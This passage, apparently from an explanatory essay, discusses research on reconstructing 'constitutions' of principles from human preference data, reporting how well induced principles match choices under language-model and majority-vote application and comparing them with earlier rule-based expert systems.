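Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them, and that quite different constitutions can fit the same data. Some constitutions favoured wordy or redundant answers, which the people choosing probably did not intend. In two larger collections, the overly long answer won about 57 per cent of the time when the principle favouring such answers applied. Asking people for their reasons might not have revealed this, much as the shoppers choosing stockings never mentioned position. But length might also have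 stood in for another quality, such as thoroughness.

### A list of principles is not a program

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constitution leaves out how to combine its principles. Suppose one principle favours accurate answers and another favours short ones. If the accurate answer is long, the constitution does not determine which principle takes priority.

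They compared two ways of applying the same list. In one, a language model read all the principles and chose an answer. In the other, a model judged which answer each principle favoured, and a majority vote decided. They also tested an improved method that discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where those principles failed. The table gives averages over three collections of human preferences and six model set-ups, for pairs not used to find the principles.

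| Result on new pairs | Original method | Improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the human choice, language model deciding | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Matched the human choice, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The two ways of deciding agreed | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The constitutions captured a real but modest part of what people preferred, since guessing between two answers would match half their choices. Michalski and Chilausky's induced rules matched experts' diagnoses far more often, but each plant was described by a fixed list of recorded features. Conversations have no such list, and the people who judge them may disagree, in which case no constitution could match them all.

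The improved method made the majority vote nearly as accurate as the language model. That is useful for inspecting the decision, because a reader can count votes but cannot see how a language model weighs 30 principles. The vote and the model still gave different answers on more than a fifth of the pairs.

The wording of a principle did not determine its meaning, either. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0 per cent of the time. Even within a single model, agreement was only 80.5 per cent. This resembles Clancey's concept broadening, except that a principle's effect can change when a different model applies it, without anyone editing the list.

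MYCIN's rules also left much unstated, but its interpreter applied them by a fixed procedure, so a patient reader could work out their conclusions. When a language model applies a constitution, people can read the constitution, but the procedure that turns it into decisions is about as opaque as the decisions the constitution was meant to explain.

The method accepts choices made by language models, but both papers tested it mainly on human preferences, so their figures may not hold for these models. A single model might be more consistent than a crowd of people and easier to summarise, and it is certainly easier to question. A researcher who suspects that a model favours long answers can pad one answer without adding information and see whether the model's choice changes. The researcher could also ask the model for its reasons, but would have to check that explanation too.
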